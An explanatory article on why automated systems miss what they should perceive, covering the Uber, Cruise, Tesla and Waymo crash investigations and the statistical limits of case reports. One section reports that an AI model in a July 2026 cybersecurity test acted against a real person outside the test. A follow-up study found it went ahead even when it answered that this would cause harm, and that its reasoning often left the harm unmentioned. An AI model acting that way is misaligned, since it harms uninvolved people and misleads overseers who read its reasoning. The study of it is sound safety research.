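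The technical investigation found no hardware or software failure, much as Uber's system had reported none. Koopman takes this as a reason to consider functions that work as designed but are inadequate for the situation, as well as components that break. However, the two systems lost information at different points. The Uber car's sensors clearly measured the woman's changing position, but its software discarded the record of her earlier positions. In the Cruise case, the lidar failed to capture part of the scene, while the camera captured the legs but the software failed to represent them as part of a person.

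People also received an incomplete account. Within seconds, the taxi sent its remote assistance centre a three-second video that covered only the collision. Staff connected to live video and sound while the taxi was still moving, and apparently knew about the dragging almost at once. But Cruise's crisis team in San Francisco had to work it out for itself early the next morning. Although the company then knew about the dragging, it failed to volunteer the information to the authorities, so this last omission was not a failure of perception.

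### What the companies changed

Uber changed its software to keep an object's tracking history when the label changes, which addresses the loss of information from the system's representation of the object. When a collision was unavoidable, the car would now brake as hard as the software allowed to reduce the impact. Uber also kept Volvo's warning and braking systems on during automated driving, which gave the car a second detector that processed the scene in its own way. The NTSB also reports that Uber put a second operator in each car and monitored operators' attention in real time.

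Cruise recalled the collision-detection software in 950 vehicles and issued an update. The company said the updated software would have kept the taxi still after the October collision, but did not say whether it would recognise a person under the car. Staying still is safer either way, but if the software still can't represent a trapped person, its account of the event will omit the person.

Neither programme lasted long enough to test these changes at length. Uber agreed to sell its self-driving unit in December 2020, and General Motors announced in December 2024 that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxis.

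### Cars that did not detect their own poor visibility

A more recent investigation concerns Tesla's driver-assistance system, Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, which was supposed to detect when its view of the road was poor. FSD perceives the road only through cameras, and the human driver has to supervise it. In March 2026, the US road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), published the results of the investigation's first stage in *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions*.

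When Tesla began to phase out radar in 2021, it added software to detect when the cameras' view had deteriorated. NHTSA identified nine crashes in conditions such as glare or airborne dust, one of them fatal. In the crashes the agency reviewed, the software did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or warned the driver only immediately before the crash. Tesla's records showed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each one FSD had either lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

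A warning about poor visibility is useful even though it doesn't identify what the cameras have missed, because the driver can look at the road directly. But the warning system can fail in the same conditions as the perception system. A driver who takes the absence of a warning as confirmation that the cameras are working well may then be worse off than with no warning system.

The log can record when the software lost track of a vehicle, but investigators need video or other outside evidence to learn of a vehicle that the software never detected.

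Tesla has developed an update and estimates that it might have made a difference in three of the nine crashes. NHTSA did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it. The agency has moved its investigation, which covers about 2.4 million vehicles, to a more detailed stage, so these findings are not final.

A car may also detect its own uncertainty and request help. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo taxi in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus and asked a remote assistant, "is this a school bus with active signals?" The NTSB reports that the assistant answered "No", and that the taxi then drove past while the bus still had its stop arms out. The taxi's question was the right one, and was what would be called a presence check in the terms used for clinical notes. Once the taxi had accepted the wrong answer, its own account would again have been coherent. The school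 district had reported several similar incidents, and in November 2026 NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

### A model that had the information

In all the car cases except Waymo's, better perception might have prevented or reduced the harm. An incident at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, looked similar at first. During a cybersecurity test in July 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took harmful actions against a real person who had nothing to do with the test. In its reasoning, the model had described its targets as simulated. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm resulted.

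Taken at face value, the model's reasoning suggests that it had failed to recognise a real person. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* by recreating the situation in a simulation. They added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the target was a real person outside the test, then either let the model continue its task or asked it directly about the target.

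After about four additions, the model more often than not answered that going ahead would harm a real person and was outside the task's scope. But the rate of harmful action did not fall. Even with all 16 additions, the model went ahead in every observed run.

Failed perception doesn't explain why the model went ahead, because the information was in the input and the model could use it to answer a question. If a blind spot had been the cause, supplying the missing information should have changed the model's behavior in at least some runs, just as supplying unread paragraphs corrected some wrong answers in Diehl and Lim's experiment.

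A further test makes it unlikely that the model overlooked the added text. When the researchers also added an explicit instruction not to proceed, the model went ahead in only 3 of 25 runs, so it evidently processed the instruction most of the time. Those three runs are still alarming, but the contrast suggests that information about the target influenced the model less than a direct order did.

The cause of the conduct is less clear. Järviniemi and colleagues suspect a form of "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours conclusions that let it finish the task. In support of this, all the clearly invalid arguments they found favoured the conclusion that the target was simulated rather than a real person. They acknowledge that their evidence about the cause is indirect. Another possibility is that the model doesn't consider the harm unless a question raises it, so it has the information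 but doesn't use it when deciding what to do.

Depending on the model, only 11% to 57% of the runs with harmful action contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems. Without the direct questions, an overseer who read the reasoning in the other runs might have concluded that the models did not know anyone could be hurt.

The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions depends on the question. Six of seven models often went ahead in situations where they answered that doing so would harm real people. When the researchers asked only whether the target was real, the gap was clear in just three models. All of these results come from simulations, and the models sometimes considered in their reasoning that they might be in one, which could have affected the rates. Järviniemi and colleagues don't think this undermines their main findings about Mythos 5.

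An overseer should try to establish which kind of failure occurred before choosing a remedy. Another sensor might have helped the Cruise taxi recognise a trapped person. More information about the target did not help Mythos 5, and AISI responded by strengthening the barriers that stop a model from acting outside a test, whatever the model believes.

### How far individual cases can be trusted

Case reports usually contain more detail than controlled experiments. The Uber log records a failure that passed through several stages in less than six seconds, on a real road, with an operator who was not watching. This one case is enough to disprove the claim that a system without a reported fault must have perceived its surroundings correctly.

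Investigators chose these cases because something had gone wrong. The audits of clinical notes could count errors in ordinary notes, but a crash report leaves out the trips on which the same software made the same mistake and nobody was hurt. Uber's cars had driven that route in Tempe about 50,000 times. The NTSB lists 37 earlier crashes and incidents involving Uber's automated test cars, most of which occurred when another vehicle hit the Uber car, but it doesn't report how often the software kept changing an object's label.

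To see why that figure matters, suppose a fleet encounters 9,000 pedestrians away from crosswalks and has three crashes, two of them after the software kept changing the pedestrian's label. The table shows two possibilities for all 9,000 encounters.

| Encounters with changing labels | Crash rate with changing labels | Crash rate with stable labels |
|---|---|---|
| 900 of 9,000 | 1 in 450 | 1 in 8,100 |
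| 6,000 of 9,000 | 1 in 3,000 | 1 in 3,000 |

In the first row, changing labels are associated with an 18-fold increase in risk, while in the second they make no difference. An investigator with only the three crash reports could not tell these possibilities apart.

Investigators could establish the mechanism of the Uber crash without such statistics. They knew how the software worked, so they could tell that it had discarded the history it needed to predict the woman's path. But they couldn't tell from one crash how dangerous this design was overall, or whether it was a bigger problem than other faults that had not yet killed anyone.

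From past driving data and simulations, Cruise estimated that its collision software could cause another collision with a risk of serious injury once every 10 million to 100 million miles. The estimate covers only the failure that the October crash had revealed. Even at the higher rate, a fleet that drove a million test miles would have about a 90% chance of never encountering the problem. Ordinary testing is therefore unlikely to reveal a blind spot this rare, and a serious accident may be the first sign of it.

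An investigation can also miss cases because of the system it is investigating. Tesla told NHTSA that limits in its data and labelling had prevented it from uniformly identifying all relevant crashes, and NHTSA believes this may have led to under-reporting. A company that searches its records for crashes in poor visibility can find only those that a person or software has labelled that way. If the car failed to detect the poor visibility, that label may well be missing.

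An account of a crash also depends on who writes it. In its recall filing, Cruise describes the Nissan throwing the woman onto the ground in front of the taxi. Koopman, working from the reports Cruise commissioned, finds that she was at least partly on the taxi's bonnet before it ran over her. Someone who read only the filing would have a slightly different idea of what the taxi's sensors had a chance to detect. Koopman also notes that the commissioned reports excluded safety engineering from their scope, so they don't recommend how to design a better system.

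Better records would help with some of these problems. The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* covers two crashes in which Ford cars hit stationary vehicles at highway speed. After investigating them, the NTSB called for requirements to record crash data and notify the authorities automatically. Fewer crashes should then go uncounted, but data saved only when there is a crash would still be biased towards bad outcomes. To learn how often a system misses something without consequences, investigators would also need logs from a random sample of uneventful trips, along with video or another independent record of what was on the road.
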